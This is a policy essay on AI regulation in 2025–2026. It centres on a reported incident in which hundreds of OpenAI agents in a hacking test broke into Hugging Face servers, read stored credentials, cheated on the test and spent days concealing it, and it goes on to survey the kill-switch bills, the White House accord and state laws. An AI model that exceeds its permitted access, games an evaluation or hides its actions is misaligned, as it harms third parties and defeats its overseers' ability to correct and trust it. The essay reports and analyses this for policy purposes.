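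The companies had already begun to change. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, which went further than the new law. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably caused much of this change, as supporters of waiting to regulate would predict. Their argument is weaker on timing, because the danger became widely known only after a bereaved mother sued.

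### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could hack computers. Some of the agents went beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the testimony that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave to senators on 30 September. Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in. He called the break-in an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on the test, which the agents then spent days trying to conceal.

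Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

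Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face hack. In August, Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the cost to OpenAI in the millions of dollars, a trivial sum for a company of its size. The hack was a minor disaster by the usual measures, but it is important because of what it revealed. It fits the definition of a warning shot unusually well. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots."

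The scale of the incident became public after about six weeks, when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their review in late August. Early reports had mentioned one or two agents, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI was much more open than the WBC or the amateur boxing association had been with their internal studies, but it requested the review itself, chose the reviewers and limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July.

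Two later disclosures make the breach look less like an isolated event. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier, much as NASA's managers had before the loss of Challenger. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many such incidents never reach the public.

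### Congress from July to September

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, within days of the news. According to Stan (2026), *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm", after consulting two other officials. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence. The bill closely matches the incident, but OpenAI did not know that its model was misbehaving, and a shutdown order helps only if somebody knows.

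On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks under one national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The breach cannot have inspired the bill, which was the kind of proposal that people who plan for a policy window want to have ready. Trahan and Obernolte had already published a draft on 4 June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

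The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler followed with the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. It would give NIST, the government's standards institute, a year to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents, including tamper-proof logs and a running inventory of agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company that would presumably gain sales from the standards.

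By mid-September senators were also negotiating a broader law. Their draft would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Republican senator John Kennedy was preparing his own kill-switch bill.

Almost nobody in Congress expected these bills to pass soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) partly blamed President Trump's opposition to regulation. The breach was evidently not enough to make Congress act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quoted Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat: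 "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Rahm Emanuel, once Barack Obama's chief of staff, said he had never known an industry or a chief executive to ask for regulation. So some of the companies had the political will that Kingdon describes, but the White House did not, and Congress had little time left to act. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged on 16 September that the chance to act before November's elections was essentially gone.

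On the same day, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other organisations in asking Senate leaders for binding standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). In their letter, the groups cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers, and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weak federal ones.

The Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Warner still tried to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and a Republican objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed. Seven weeks later the Senate approved the boxing act without objection.

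At the hearing of 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that existing negligence and consumer laws might apply but would produce years of confusing cases. Criminal laws fit less well because they usually depend on human intent. Ohm suggested strict liability, which requires payment for harm without proof of carelessness, when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would not have covered Hugging Face unless a court counted its servers as critical infrastructure.

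The senators disagreed mostly about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, both feared that American restraint would give China the lead. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet so heavily would let AI agents operate unchecked. Altman declined an invitation to testify.

### The White House accord

The day before the hearing, President Trump had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary commitments, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to Musk's SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight as the main promises. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the document "morally binding" and interprets it as Washington's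 answer to the summer's safety failures.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. The table lists the deadlines that Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Put some of its own staff in charge of checking that models are safe |
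| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet to check whether it is keeping its promises |

The breach influenced these promises. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls must ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

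Speed is the best argument for the accord. The companies signed it less than three months after the breach, and they are due to have auditors before the end of the year. If Congress passed its strongest pending bill tomorrow, most of it would not apply for 18 months. The companies also know better than any agency which controls are workable, and the government had little experience of its own to draw on. The accord also doesn't rule out a law. It refers to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. Amodei called the accord "a start". Private companies likewise followed NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA without any legal duty to do so.

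The main objection to the pact is that a company faces no penalty for breaking its commitments. The companies also remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*. Each company hires its own auditor, writes its own minimum standards and picks the directors who will check them. The pact sets no deadline for the audits and does not say whether anyone outside will see the findings. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. ARI's complaint that earlier voluntary promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" applies here too.

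Boxing's new industry-run model has the same weakness, because a unified boxing organisation pays for its own extra doctor. But its officials at least risk a fine or prison if they knowingly break the conditions.

It is unclear how much the breach changed federal policy, because the accord extended an approach that the White House had already chosen. On 2 June, before the breach, Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls the change "a full circle", since Trump had cancelled the Biden administration's AI order on his first day in office, about 17 months earlier.

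### What was pending in December

In the first week of December, members of Congress produced three serious bills on the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table lists them alongside the earlier measures.

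| Measure | Date in 2026 | Main idea | Status on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Not law |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | Mostly voluntary security standards for agents | Not law |
| Warner's AI safety bill | By 1 October | Safety rules for AI | Blocked by an objection |
| White House accord | 29 September | Internal controls, auditors, board oversight | In effect, but voluntary |
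| FRONTIER Act, revised | Early December | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Early December | Federal approval before each release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Early December | Government testers inside companies, liability for developers | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models become more capable, and require human oversight of AI research done by AI. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which would cover a victim like Hugging Face. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues consider its 18-month delay its biggest problem, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

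None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, whereas the leading drafts in June and September would have. The incidents may have persuaded members that states should keep their powers, but the shift is at least partly due to a change in who was writing the bills. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, is not a sponsor of the new version, and Democrats had won the House in November.

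Five months is too soon to call this a failure. Congress took 14 years to pass a boxing safety law after Duk Koo Kim's death, and the drug act of 1938 took eight months to pass after the elixir deaths, even with a bill already pending. The breach also met only some of the five conditions that AI governance researchers found behind treaties made after a shock. The evidence about its cause was clear and remedies were available, but nobody had died, no expert regulator was ready to enforce a new law, and the president wanted no binding rules.

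### Laws passed without a disaster

Several governments had already acted. The four laws below deal with the most advanced models, though the European act also covers many other uses of AI.

| Law | Signed or adopted | Applies from | Main duties for developers of advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | In stages from February 2025 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
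| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois is the only case where the dates are close. The governor signed SB 315 in the month of the breach, but the legislature normally finishes its spring session at the end of May, so its members had almost certainly voted before the agents attacked anyone. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls SB 315 the first state law to require yearly audits of large frontier developers. The law requires roughly what the White House accord asks companies to promise.

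These legislatures acted mostly in response to arguments and advances in the technology. The European Commission proposed its act in April 2021, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. California's law, SB 53, came out of the failure of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, and a report by experts he then appointed. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

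These laws show that a legislature can act before a disaster, though not necessarily before anyone is harmed. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because its tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The harm in cases like this builds up slowly, more like a boxer's dementia than a death in the ring. These cases still shaped the European debate about high-risk uses of AI and influenced a law.

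The laws also require much less than a licence or a ban would. SB 53 lets a company write its own safety framework, then requires the company to publish and follow it. This addresses one of Sunstein's worries about precaution, because little is lost if the precaution turns out to be unnecessary. The company still decides how safe is safe enough, but the state can fine it for breaking its own rules, unlike under the accord.

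### Lobbying

Industry lobbying explains much of what the laws leave out. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI urged California to accept compliance with European or federal commitments as enough. New York's legislature passed a tougher RAISE Act, which banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

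In July 2025, executives of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The companies' complaint was reasonable, since the technical standards they were supposed to meet were not ready.

American AI companies have mostly tried to replace state laws with a single federal standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Following fifty different sets of state rules would be expensive, and boxing shows how badly such a patchwork can work. But a boxing promoter can escape a strict state by moving the fight, while an AI developer would have to stop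 serving customers there, so strict states have more power over AI companies than over promoters.

Some of the money goes to elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending to be far higher in the 2028 election than in the 2026 midterms. Most of this fits Stigler's account of how industries influence regulation, though he might not have expected leading firms in one industry to fund opposite sides.

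### Enforcement so far

Only SB 53 and parts of the EU act were in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the breach.

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the incident. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that spent days hiding their cheating might meet that description, since OpenAI was testing their hacking rather than their honesty. The company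 could argue that the risk of catastrophe had not risen materially.

The public cannot easily find out how OpenAI interpreted the clause. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The same office receives companies' summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public knows least about. Detailed reports could help an attacker, but secrecy makes weak enforcement harder to detect than it was in boxing, where GAO could examine the commissions' files.

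The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. The accusation shows how the law is meant to work, because nobody could have made it without a published framework, but it is still far from a penalty.

On 29 September, within hours of the signing of the accord, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the breach. It sued under California's law against unauthorised computer access, which dates from the 1980s, rather than an AI law. The nonprofit wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".
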